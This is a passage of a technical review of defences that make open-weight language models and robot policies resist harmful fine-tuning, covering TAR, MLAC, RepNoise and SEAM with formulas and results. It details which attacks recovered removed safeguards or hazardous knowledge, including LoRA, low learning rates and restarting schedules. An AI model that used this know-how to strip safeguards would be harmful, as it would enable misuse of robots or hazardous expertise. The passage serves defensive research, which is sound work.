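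Making a model harmful is not enough if the attack also ruins it. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, a benchmark of attacks on 21 open language models, count an attack as successful only if the model complies with more harmful requests and keeps most of its general ability. In their main results, its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning may fall by at most 10%. Let $h(\theta)$ be the harmfulness of a model with weights $\theta$, $c(\theta)$ its capability, and $\varphi$ the most harmfulness the developer will accept. If an attack $A$ turns the released weights $\theta_0$ into $A(\theta_0)$, the tamper resistance of $\theta_0$ is the cost of the cheapest attack that works:

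$$R(\theta_0) = \min_A \big\{ \text{cost}(A) : h(A(\theta_0)) > \varphi \ \text{ and } \ c(A(\theta_0)) \ge 0.9\, c(\theta_0) \big\}$$

Because $R$ is a minimum, a defence that holds against 25 attacks but fails against an easy 26th is only as good as its resistance to the 26th. Each successful attack that a tester finds therefore sets an upper bound on $R$, but failed attacks don't establish a lower bound.

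For robots, the capability term $c$ should measure the movement the harm requires, because a saboteur who wants one harmful movement doesn't need the robot to keep unrelated skills such as folding laundry. Safe/unsafe twins provide this measure because success on the harmless twin shows that the policy still has the skill.

A test of a robot policy should also report how many demonstrations an attack needs, as well as how many training steps. Work on language models usually counts only steps, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it unclear whether finding the training data would slow an attacker down. In robotics it might, because a person has to steer the robot through each demonstration, although shared datasets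 and simulators reduce this obstacle.

None of this covers malicious prompts, which leave the weights unchanged. For example, someone might try to get a refusing robot to put a power bank on a stove by calling the stove "the warm shelf". Tamirisa and colleagues exclude such attacks, known as jailbreaks, from their definition. A policy could refuse every disguised instruction but lose its refusals after a short training run, or keep them through a long run and still follow a disguised instruction. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, found that their defence against retraining, RepNoise, did not change a chat model's robustness to adversarial prompts. Developers would have to test resistance to retraining and resistance to malicious prompts separately.

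### Four conditions, restated for a robot

The same group set out four conditions for a successful defence in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024):

- **Resistance:** harmful training fails, or costs more than the attacker can afford.
- **Stability:** before any fine-tuning, the protected model does harmless tasks about as well as the unprotected one.
- **Generalisation:** the defence holds against harmful examples that the developer did not have.
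- **Trainability:** harmless fine-tuning reaches about the same performance in about the same number of steps.

Tamper resistance alone is easy to achieve. Tamirisa and colleagues note that a developer could make a model very resistant but useless by overwriting its weights with noise.

The table gives one possible test of each condition for a robot policy, with illustrative thresholds. The 6% is the rate at which Chen and colleagues' refusal-trained π0 still committed to hazardous tasks in simulation, and the 70% is the success rate the Siemens team required before moving to its next round.

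| Condition | Possible test for a robot policy |
|---|---|
| Resistance | No attack using up to 1,000 demonstrations and 100,000 steps raises the unsafe commit rate above 6% while keeping 90% of the policy's success on the safe twins |
| Stability | As released, the policy's success rate on robots it already supports is within 5 percentage points of the unprotected version's |
| Generalisation | The policy passes the resistance test on a hazard category and a type of arm that the developer left out when building the defence |
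| Trainability | On an arm absent from the pretraining data, the policy reaches 70% success with at most 20% more demonstrations and 20% more steps than the unprotected version |

The resistance test depends heavily on $\varphi$. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* offers two ways to set it. The strict threshold is the guarded model's harmfulness before the attack, which is 6% here. The loose threshold only requires the attacked model to be less harmful than an unprotected model after the same attack, and the paper does not regard this as a real defence. For π0, the 61% commit rate measured before refusal training is a rough stand-in for the loose threshold. A tampered policy that scored 40% would pass the loose test but still bring the object to the point just before harm in two runs out of five.

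The paper also recommends attacking with a range of learning rates, from too low to learn anything to high enough to wreck the model. A robot test would also have to vary which weights the attacker trains: all of them, LoRA matrices, the action head alone, or a new head. Attacks on the head alone deserve particular attention because ordinary chat models have no equivalent part, so the language-model results give little guidance.

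Stability is simple to define but hard to measure on a robot. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports that a protected Llama 2 model lost half a percentage point on a broad knowledge test and 4.6 points on school science questions. Language benchmarks can detect differences of this size because a model can answer thousands of questions quickly, whereas a robot has to physically carry out every trial. If two policies each succeed about 80% of the time, measuring the difference between them to within five points takes roughly 500 trials per policy.

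Developers can test whether a defence generalises by withholding some types of harm while building it, then attacking with those types. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues did this with five categories of harmful question, including crime and privacy. RepNoise resisted these attacks but failed on questions from a separately compiled dataset. HazardArena's seven hazard categories would allow a similar test for robots. But the attacker also chooses the robot, and the same movement is represented by different numbers on different arms. A defence trained to resist certain sequences of numbers might therefore fail to block the same hazard on another robot.

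A test of trainability needs a task that the model does badly before fine-tuning and well afterwards. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues used tasks such as turning sentences about video games into structured records. On that task, an ordinary Llama 2 chat model's overlap with the reference answers rose from 0.19 to 0.83, and the RepNoise version's rose from 0.20 to 0.83. Suitable robot tasks are easy to find, because controlling almost any unfamiliar arm would qualify. However, the language models were trained for only one pass through each dataset, and a defence has much more opportunity to interfere with training during an integrator's run of tens of thousands of steps.

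The four conditions also omit a test of whether resistance survives harmless fine-tuning. They test resistance and trainability separately, each starting from the released weights, but a robot policy is used after embodiment fine-tuning. Some users then publish the fine-tuned version, and an attacker could start from that. The RepNoise experiments include a small test of this sequence, in which the same harmful attack followed harmless fine-tuning on each of five datasets. In four cases harmfulness stayed at or below 0.08, the score when the released model was attacked directly. In the fifth it reached 0.27, which suggests that harmless training can weaken a defence. A robot developer should repeat the resistance test on policies that an integrator has already fine-tuned.

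### Strong and weak resistance

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* distinguishes two levels of resistance. Under strong resistance, no amount of training makes the model unacceptably harmful. If $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps of the attack,

$$h(\theta_t) \le \varphi \quad \text{for every } t$$

Under weak resistance, the attack eventually works but takes more steps than the attacker can run. $R$, as defined earlier, is infinite under strong resistance and large but finite under weak resistance.

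Experiments cannot establish strong resistance, because someone might always train for longer or find a better attack. The paper suggests that a theoretical proof would be needed, and proposes cryptographic schemes in which nobody can modify the weights without authorisation. Defences that work through training aim for weaker resistance. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it, and Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also proved that, for a broad class of defences that slow training, an attacker who understands the method can restore the original speed by adding layers to the model. The resources this takes grow only in proportion to the model's size.

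Weak resistance could still be worth having, depending on the threat. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues distinguish a safety regime, in which nobody is trying to break the defence and the aim is to prevent accidents, from a security regime with motivated attackers. An integrator who erodes a refusal by accident belongs to the safety regime. A modest delay may be enough to prevent this in a chat model, but with a robot policy the accident would happen during the long training run that the integrator needs. A defence that slowed all training would therefore protect the refusal only by delaying the integrator's work. Their method, SpecDef, has this limitation because it impedes training on any data, harmful or not.

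A robot policy therefore needs to make harmful training much slower while barely affecting legitimate training. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) includes this requirement in its definition of immunization, although its analysis covers a much simpler case, in which the attacker trains only a linear layer on top of a linear model. The delay would also have to be long. A saboteur has the same tools as a small integrator, so there is no reason to assume that they will stop after a few hundred steps. If integrators routinely train for tens of thousands of steps, a defence has to withstand at least that many steps of harmful training.

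### A two-number example

A model with only two weights shows why a delay can be both easy to create and of little use. It is an illustration and does not represent any published defence. The model multiplies its weights $a$ and $b$, and the attacker wants the product to equal 1. The loss is

$$L = (ab - 1)^2$$

Let the learning rate be 0.05 and let $a$ and $b$ start at the same value $x$. They then stay equal, and each training step changes both to

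$$x_{\text{new}} = x + 0.1\,x\,(1 - x^2)$$

While $x$ is small, the bracket is close to 1 and $x$ grows by about 10% per step. Starting from $x = 0.01$, the product $ab$ passes one half at step 48. If the developer defends the model by releasing it with $x = 0.0001$ instead, the product passes one half at step 97. Making the starting value one hundred times smaller only doubles the time, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the reduction. To gain 10,000 steps this way, the developer would have to shrink the starting value by a factor of about $10^{414}$, which would make it too small to store as a standard 64-bit number.

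The attacker can easily get around the delay. Doubling the learning rate to 0.1 brings the defended model to one half in 51 steps, almost as fast as the undefended one at the original rate. An attacker who knows what the developer did can multiply both weights by 100 and remove the delay. If the developer sets both weights to exactly zero, training never makes progress at any learning rate, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other. The attacker can overcome this apparently strong resistance by changing the weights to 0.01.

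Now suppose an integrator has a harmless task that also needs $ab = 1$. The integrator's training follows the same path and takes the same 97 steps, because the loss does not depend on the task's purpose. To delay only the attacker, the developer would need a weight that the harmful task depends on and the harmless one does not. When two robot tasks share a movement, it is far from obvious that such a weight exists.

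### Why trainability counts for more in robotics

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* calls trainability optional, on the grounds that a model nobody can retrain is still protected. In a small trial described in its appendix, the researchers trained a Llama 2 chat model to prefer refusals over harmful answers to a set of questions. After 75 steps of harmful training, the model's answers scored 1.22 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the same as before the attack, but it could no longer learn a harmless video-game task. The researchers present the trial as a demonstration of how to measure the conditions, but consider it too small to establish even weak resistance.

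Many people use a chat model as released, so a defence that stopped it from learning would inconvenience only those who wanted to fine-tune it. Nearly everyone who uses a robot policy wants to fine-tune it, and a version that could not learn would be about as useful to them as one overwritten with noise. This argument would weaken if open policies became as general as Physical Intelligence reports π0.7 to be.

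Poor trainability could also undermine resistance. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* warns that people with harmless aims would be under pressure to undo a defence that stopped them from training the model. In robotics, these would be companies and laboratories with graphics cards, engineers and a commercial reason to succeed. If just one of them published a version without the defence, a saboteur could download it instead of having to remove the defence themselves.

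A partial loss of trainability might be hard to notice. After Nguyen and colleagues protected a Llama 2 model, it learned to classify film reviews by sentiment about as well as the original and to sort news articles slightly better. On mathematical word problems, by far the hardest of the three tasks, it reached 16.0% accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 18.2% for the original. If robot policies behaved similarly, a developer who tested only simple pick-and-place would miss the loss, which would appear in harder work such as the Siemens packaging task.

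## Adversarial meta-learning: training against simulated retraining

One family of defences simulates the attack during the developer's own training. The developer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful data as a saboteur would (the inner loop), and measures how harmful the copy has become. The developer then adjusts the original weights (the outer loop) so that the next copy is less harmful after the same fine-tuning, and repeats the process many times. Researchers call this adversarial meta-learning because it trains how a model responds to further training.

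### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed this approach for pretrained models that anyone can download. One of the misuses they had in mind is close to robotics: someone could adapt an open image-recognition model to turn commercial drones into weapons. Their goal was a model that gives a saboteur no advantage over starting from scratch. They measure the advantage on a harmful task with $n$ training examples as

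$$\mathcal{E}^n(\theta) = \max_{f}\, M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f}\, M\big(f(\theta^r, D_n)\big)$$

where $f$ is a fine-tuning procedure the attacker might choose, $D_n$ is the attacker's dataset, $M$ is performance on the harmful task, and $\theta^r$ is a set of random weights. If $\mathcal{E}^n$ is zero or less, the pretraining is worth nothing to the attacker. Because it counts examples, this measure suits robots well.

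Their algorithm, MLAC (meta-learned adversarial censoring), trains the copy on the harmful task for $K$ steps and records its harmful-task loss $\ell_h$ after each one. The outer loop then updates the original weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\Big[\ell_d(\theta) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell_h(\theta_k)\Big]$$

Here $\theta_k$ are the copy's weights after $k$ steps, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\ell_d$ is the loss on a task the developer wants to keep. The minus sign before the sum makes the update increase the attacker's loss. MLAC also strengthens the simulated attacker during training by optimizing its output layer and learning rate to make the attack succeed.

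Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies. The harmless task was to identify each person's profession, and the harmful one was to infer their gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their" because, with the original pronouns left in, even a randomly initialised model could exceed 90% accuracy on gender after ten examples. The attacker could try 50 combinations of learning rate, batch size, number of steps and frozen layers, and pick the best one using the test data, which a real attacker would not have.

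The protected model learned to infer gender about as badly as a model with random weights, whatever the size of the attacker's dataset. An older method, which removes gender information from the model without simulating any retraining, had no visible effect once the attacker fine-tuned. Simulating 16 steps of retraining was enough to protect against attackers who trained for up to 1,000.

That last result explains much of the later interest in the method, since a defence would be impractical if the developer had to simulate every attack at full length. But the test was easy because it used a tiny model and a harmful task with only two possible answers. It also provides little evidence about trainability. The protected model learned to identify professions from few examples better than ordinary BERT-tiny did, but MLAC had trained it on professions throughout. Henderson and colleagues left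 to future work whether the protected model can still learn harmless tasks it has never seen, which is the question that matters to an integrator.

### TAR, step by step

Tamirisa and colleagues adapted the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with eight billion parameters. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), has five ingredients.

TAR starts from a model that already has a safeguard, which need not resist tampering. In most of the experiments, the aim was to remove expert knowledge relevant to biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The initial safeguard assigns each token (a word or part of a word) a fixed random vector, then trains the model so that its hidden states (its internal numerical representations) point towards those vectors when it reads text on the restricted subject. In an earlier version of the paper, Tamirisa and colleagues reported that this step alone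 cut accuracy on biosecurity questions to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but that fine-tuning attacks brought it back up to 59.4% on average.

Each outer step samples a simulated attacker that trains a copy of the model for 64 steps. For biosecurity, there were six attackers, which combined three training datasets with two learning rates. One dataset started with harmless text and switched to restricted text partway through. Tamirisa and colleagues added it because attacks of this kind had broken an earlier version of the defence. Average accuracy after attack was 50.2% without this dataset and 31.3% with it.

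**A tamper-resistance loss.** After the simulated attack, TAR measures how badly the attack went, on restricted text that the attacker did not train on. MLAC simply reverses the attacker's own loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on a chat model, the attacker's loss shot up over the first few simulated steps but stayed low at later ones, so an attacker only had to keep going. They chose instead to maximise the entropy of the attacked model's predictions:

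$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$ coming next. Entropy is highest when the model considers every token equally likely, which for Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens gives about 11.76. Minimising $\mathcal{L}_{TR} = -H$ pushes the attacked model towards random guessing, and in training this eventually worked at all 64 steps.

**A retain loss.** To keep the model useful, TAR trains it on ordinary text and penalises changes to its hidden states:

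$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{LM}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_S}(x)\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{LM}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token, $h_\theta(x)$ stands for the hidden states on text $x$, and $\theta_S$ for the weights after the initial safeguard. The full objective combines the two losses, with $A$ again standing for an attack:

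$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{TR}\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[\mathcal{L}_{TR}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

**An approximation.** To improve the released weights, the developer needs to know how changing them would change the outcome of the attack. If the attacker uses plain gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$, the exact answer involves the product

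$$\frac{\partial \theta_K}{\partial \theta} = (I - \alpha H_{K-1})\cdots(I - \alpha H_1)(I - \alpha H_0)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss at step $k$. Computing its effect means working backwards through all 64 steps, which is very expensive for a model with billions of parameters. TAR replaces the whole product with $I$. In practice it takes the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{TR}$ at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the original ones. This ignores the way a change in the starting point would bend the attacker's path.

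A second economy is to reuse each simulated attack. A run of 64 steps passes through the end points of all the shorter runs, so TAR measures the loss at several points along the way, for example every fourth step. Put together, the procedure for restricting knowledge looks like this:

```
θ ← weights with the initial safeguard
repeat 750 times:
    choose a simulated attacker
    θ' ← copy of θ
    g ← 0
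    for step = 1 to 64:
        update θ' with one step of the attacker's training
        every 4th step: g ← g + (gradient of L_TR at θ') / 16
    r ← gradient of L_retain at θ
    θ ← θ − η (λ_TR · g + λ_retain · r)
release θ
```

The inner loop accounts for most of the computation, at 750 × 64 = 48,000 simulated attack steps. Tamirisa and colleagues trained on eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

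### What the attacks recovered

The published evaluation used 26 attackers in biosecurity and 24 each in chemical security and cybersecurity. Each attacker trained the model for 500 steps by default. After each attack, Tamirisa and colleagues tested the model on multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous expertise without containing it. They measured general ability using a broad knowledge test with related subjects removed. The table includes LLMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge, for comparison.

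| | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, unprotected model | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| General knowledge, TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |
| Restricted questions, unprotected model | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Restricted questions, TAR before attack | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| Restricted questions, TAR after attack (average) | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
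| Restricted questions, LLMU after attack (average) | 61.3% | 44.3% | 41.3% |

On average, TAR resisted attack far better than LLMU but lost 10.6 percentage points of general knowledge. The developer can adjust this tradeoff by changing $\lambda_{TR}$. In the earlier version of the paper, reducing it from 4 to 1 raised general knowledge from 54.9% to 62.5% but raised post-attack accuracy on biosecurity questions from 31.3% to 40.8%.

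The biosecurity average combines results that vary enormously with the attacker's settings, as the selection in the table shows. Each row gives two results because Tamirisa and colleagues ran two variants of each attack. The variants use different learning rates, except in the row for a low learning rate, where only one of them builds up the rate gradually.

| Attack on the biosecurity model | Accuracy on restricted questions afterwards |
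|---|---|
| Restricted text, settings like those in the simulated attacks | 25%, 25% |
| Restricted text from a source not used in TAR's training | 24%, 24% |
| Harmless text only | 24%, 24% |
| A different optimiser (Adadelta) | 43%, 44% |
| A learning rate that periodically restarts | 53%, 52% |
| A learning rate at least ten times lower than in the simulated attacks | 60%, 61% |
| LoRA | 68%, 62% |

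Eighteen of the 26 attacks left accuracy at 30% or below. The other eight reached between 43% and 68%, close to the unprotected model's 70.5% at the top end. Tamper resistance is the least effort a successful attack requires, so 500 steps of LoRA is close to an upper limit on the resistance TAR achieved in biosecurity. In chemical security and cybersecurity, no attack got past 38%, although LoRA was again among the most effective.

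The failures share a cause. All the simulated attackers updated every weight, and in biosecurity they used two fairly high learning rates, so the defence was never trained against LoRA or a low rate. A slower attack worked better than a faster one. A defence that only delayed training would produce the opposite result, so TAR seems to have learned to disrupt particular kinds of training run. Tamirisa and colleagues expect that developers could fix these weaknesses by adding the missing attacks to the simulation, as they did with the mixed dataset. That may be true of each weakness once someone has found it, but attackers can choose their method after the weights are public.

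The row for harmless text is the most relevant to integrators. After 500 steps of training on text from outside the restricted subject, the four earlier methods in the comparison had accuracies of 57% to 68%, so harmless training had restored most of the restricted knowledge. TAR stayed at 24%. If the same held for robots, a method like this might prevent accidental loss of safeguards even where it could not stop a saboteur.

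The result for refusals is much weaker, and refusals are the closest counterpart to the robot safeguard that Chen and colleagues trained into π0. For these experiments, the tamper-resistance loss rewarded the attacked model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. The attackers then trained for ten passes over 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, or roughly 170 to 340 steps. Afterwards, adversarial prompts got harmful answers from the TAR model 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model. This difference of about nine percentage points came with substantial drawbacks. Tamirisa and colleagues report that before any tampering, the rate was 31.4% for TAR and 14.7% for the chat model, and that TAR lowered the conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

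### From thousands of steps to hundreds

In the abstract of the earlier version of the paper, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that adversaries could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They described 28 attackers, most of which trained for 1,000 steps, and the longest attack ran for 5,000. In the version published at ICLR in 2025, they changed "thousands" to "hundreds", defined the threat as an attacker who trains for about 500 steps, and added learning rates to the list of known weaknesses.

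Outside scrutiny probably contributed to the change. The published version thanks five researchers for discussions, including Henderson, all of whom co-wrote a December 2024 paper on how to evaluate such defences. It also averages each attack over three runs with different random seeds. The revised attacks were evidently stronger in some respect, because they recovered more knowledge from the earlier defences than the original attacks had, despite using fewer steps. For one of these defences, which trains the model to assign low probability to restricted text, the biosecurity figure rose from 57.2% to 66.0%. TAR's own biosecurity average rose from 31.3% to 35.2%.

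Robot developers need safeguards that withstand much longer fine-tuning than the published evaluation tested. An integrator's run of 10,000 to 60,000 steps is 20 to 120 times as long as the attacks in that evaluation.

### Legitimate fine-tuning of a protected model

To test whether a TAR model can still learn harmless material, Tamirisa and colleagues trained two protected models on economics texts for 800 steps. In the model with the biosecurity safeguard, accuracy on school economics questions rose from 56.7% to 64.2%, while accuracy on the restricted questions stayed at 24.0%. In the model with the cybersecurity safeguard, accuracy rose from 56.8% to 62.2% on the economics questions and from 26.3% to 27.5% on the restricted ones.

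This shows that a model protected with TAR can still learn, but not how much TAR reduces learning, because there is no figure for an unprotected model trained on the same texts. The model also started with some ability in economics, whereas an integrator's policy may start with a success rate of zero. Tamirisa and colleagues checked whether the economics training had restored restricted knowledge, but they did not attack the models again afterwards, so the training might have weakened the models' resistance.

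The learning rate is a more serious problem. The economics training used the same low rate that later let attackers recover most of the biosecurity knowledge. The protected models in the two tests were probably not identical, since their accuracy on restricted questions before fine-tuning differed (24.0% and 28.1%). But if both had the weakness, the economics test shows only that harmless training works at a rate where harmful training also works. To show that TAR blocks harmful training while allowing harmless training, researchers would have to repeat the economics run successfully at the higher rates, where harmful training failed.

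### What the ingredients would be for a robot policy

Everything in this part is inference from the language-model experiments and from the way robot policies work.

The developer would first need harmful demonstrations, some for the simulated attacker to train on and the rest for measuring the result. Simulation might supply them, since software similar to what generated Chen and colleagues' refusal demonstrations could let the robot finish the hazardous task instead. The dataset would itself be dangerous, because a saboteur who obtained it would have most of what an attack needs. Henderson and colleagues raise this risk for harmful data in general. They also assume that the developer already knows which uses are harmful. Determining this is a separate problem for robots, because the same motion can be harmless or hazardous.

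The tamper-resistance loss would have to change. High entropy makes a chat model produce random text, which tells nobody how to make a weapon, but it would make a robot arm move at random, which is dangerous near a lit stove. Entropy is also awkward to compute for flow-matching heads such as π0's, which do not assign probabilities to a list of tokens. A better target would be for the policy to keep responding to hazardous instructions by holding still or withdrawing, even after the simulated attack. The developer could measure this as the ordinary imitation error on refusal demonstrations. However, this is the robot equivalent of TAR's refusal experiment, in which the method achieved least.

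The simulated attackers should vary as widely as the attackers in a resistance test, both in learning rate and in which weights they train. They must include LoRA, because it takes little compute and was the most effective attack on TAR's biosecurity model. An attacker who installs a new action head is harder to simulate. A new head would still be nearly useless after 64 steps, so the simulated attack would fail even without the defence and give the outer loop no useful training signal. A possible remedy comes from MLAC, which keeps the attacker's output layer from one outer step to the next and continues to train it. A robot developer could do the same with a set of action heads.

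The retain set would need demonstrations from many robot bodies, or the protection might damage the policy on any arm that the set left out. Even a broad set would only preserve what the policy can do as released. Neither MLAC nor TAR includes a term that rewards the model for learning new harmless tasks quickly, and for integrators that is the main requirement. The developer could add one by simulating integrators alongside saboteurs:

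$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) + \lambda_3\,\mathbb{E}_{e}\big[\mathcal{L}_{e}(F_e(\theta))\big]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}$ is the imitation error on refusal demonstrations. $F_e$ is a short run of embodiment fine-tuning on robot $e$, and $\mathcal{L}_e$ is the imitation error on demonstrations from that robot that the run did not use. The last term is ordinary meta-learning, which optimizes the weights to adapt quickly. To test it fairly, the developer would have to keep several robots out of training entirely. On safe/unsafe twins, the first and last terms would pull many of the same weights in opposite directions.

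The computation looks feasible for a developer at TAR's scale. TAR simulates 48,000 steps, fewer than the 60,000 in Siemens's longest fine-tuning run, and π0.5 has less than half as many parameters as Llama-3-8B. Simulating integrators as well would roughly double the inner loop.

Training compute rises steeply if the defence has to withstand attacks as long as an integrator's run. TAR's published tests used attacks about eight times as long as the simulated ones. If that ratio carried over to robots, which nobody has shown, withstanding 60,000 steps would require simulated attacks of 7,500 steps. Repeating those 750 times comes to 5.6 million steps, about 117 times as many as TAR used. The approximation that makes TAR practical would probably become less accurate too, because it ignores how the starting weights affect the attacker's path, and that path can curve far more over 7,500 steps.

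## Representation noising and defences that make harmful retraining self-defeating

TAR simulates a 64-step attack before each update. Defences that need less compute simulate one step or none, and instead change the starting point for the attacker's training. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defences into two strategies. Anchoring defences try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction defences let it learn but make the training damage its general ability, so the attacker ends up with a harmful model that is of little use. RepNoise is an anchoring defence, while SEAM, CTRAP and SDD rely on self-destruction.

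### How RepNoise works

Safety training tends to leave a model's harmful abilities in place and steer around them, so an attacker only has to undo the steering. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes RepNoise as an attempt to remove the underlying information instead. The training data come in pairs: a harmful question with a harmful answer, and the same question with a refusal or other safe answer. The loss has three terms:

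$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \lambda_n \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D\big(Z_l,\, \mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) - \lambda_a \log\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \ell^{\,l}_{\text{ascent}}\Big)$$

The stability term is the ordinary prediction loss on the safe answers, and it keeps the model useful. The last term is the prediction loss on the harmful answers, measured at each of the $L$ layers. Its minus sign makes training raise this loss, and the logarithm keeps the term from outweighing the others.

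The middle term gives the method its name. $Z_l$ is the set of activations, or hidden states, that harmful answers produce at layer $l$, and $D$ measures how far their distribution is from random Gaussian noise. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy, which needs only samples from the two distributions. In its squared form it is

$$D^2(Z, N) = \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}[k(n,n')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,n)], \qquad k(u,v) = e^{-\lVert u-v\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

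where $z$ and $z'$ are activations from harmful answers, $n$ and $n'$ are samples of noise, and $\sigma$ sets the scale of the comparison. The function $k$ is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones. If harmful activations cluster together and lie far from the noise, the first expectation is large, the last is small, and the distance is high. It reaches zero only when the two distributions match.

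The harmful and safe answers respond to the same question, so the method leaves the question's words out of the noise and ascent terms. Otherwise training would damage the model's representation of the question, and the model could not refuse it sensibly. The paper's main equation and its algorithm attach the two published weights, 1 and 0.001, to opposite terms, so anyone reproducing the method needs to check the code to see which weight belongs to which term.

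Depth matters because a later layer cannot recover information that earlier layers have discarded. If only the last layers change, the earlier ones still hold structured representations of harmful text, and a short training run can reconnect them to the output. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues tested this on a 32-layer Llama 2 chat model by freezing some layers while they built the defence. The defence gave no protection when roughly the first ten layers were frozen, but worked almost as well with the last twelve frozen as with none frozen. But freezing only the final layer made it fail against one attack, which is hard to reconcile with the previous result and suggests that separate runs vary a good deal.

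The evidence that RepNoise works by removing information is weaker. A simple classifier using the most resistant model's activations distinguished harmful from harmless text almost as accurately as before, and the difference of 0.003 was not statistically significant. The classifier lost more accuracy on a version trained with different loss weights, but that version was less resistant to attacks.

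### What RepNoise resisted, and what defeated it

The main attacks used up to 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset covering 14 categories of harm. A classifier then scored the model's answers to new questions on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows selected results, including those for a version of the defence with no noise term.

| Attack on Llama 2 chat (7 billion parameters) | Undefended | Without the noise term | RepNoise |
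|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 examples, learning rate 0.00003 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 examples, learning rate 0.00003 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 examples, learning rate 0.00008 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 examples, learning rate 0.00008 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.12 |

These results are a best case because the defender trained on the same examples as the attacker, but they changed little when the two used separate halves of the dataset. RepNoise also worked on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and four smaller Qwen models, and it resisted training to produce toxic text.

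The protection was narrow. Training on 10,000 examples at a learning rate of 0.0003 raised the score to 0.74, as did training on only 100 questions from another dataset, HEx-PHI, repeated 25 times. Adding 230 other HEx-PHI questions to the defence brought the score for the HEx-PHI attack down to 0.01, so RepNoise can cover a new source of harm once the developer has samples of it. Rebuilding the defence with a different random seed raised the score after the strongest attack in the table from about 0.12 to 0.75. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and don't consider the method a comprehensive defence.

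There is better evidence for RepNoise than for TAR that a protected model can still learn harmless tasks. After training on each of five tasks that involved turning text into structured data, the RepNoise model scored within 0.01 of the unprotected one. These runs used a learning rate of 0.00008, at which RepNoise also blocked harmful training. TAR's economics test used a low learning rate at which attacks on TAR succeeded.

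Two other results are less encouraging for integrators. The protected model fully answered 71% of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, compared with 88% for the original. And when the researchers fine-tuned both models on 52,002 ordinary instructions, harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 rose from 1.16 to 2.13 with a version of RepNoise and from 1.02 to 1.68 without it. The researchers count this as a successful defence because both scores stayed low, but RepNoise did not reduce the accidental loss of safety in this test and may have made it slightly worse.

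### Making harmful training ruin the model

Some of RepNoise's low scores on other models occurred because the models collapsed rather than resisted the attack. When asked about stealing corn from the roadside, one attacked Qwen model replied, "Corn: corn corn is considered stolen by people who are eating corn". Self-destruction defences try to cause this kind of collapse deliberately.

SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, introduced, sets harmful and harmless learning against each other. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient on harmless ones. An attacker's training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta g_a$, which changes the harmless loss by approximately

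$$\Delta \ell_b \approx -\eta\, g_a^\top g_b = -\eta\,\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert \cos(g_a, g_b)$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the cosine is negative, and every step towards harmful behaviour makes the model worse at harmless tasks. SEAM therefore trains the cosine down as one of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}(\theta) + \beta \cos\big(g_a(\theta), g_b(\theta)\big)$$

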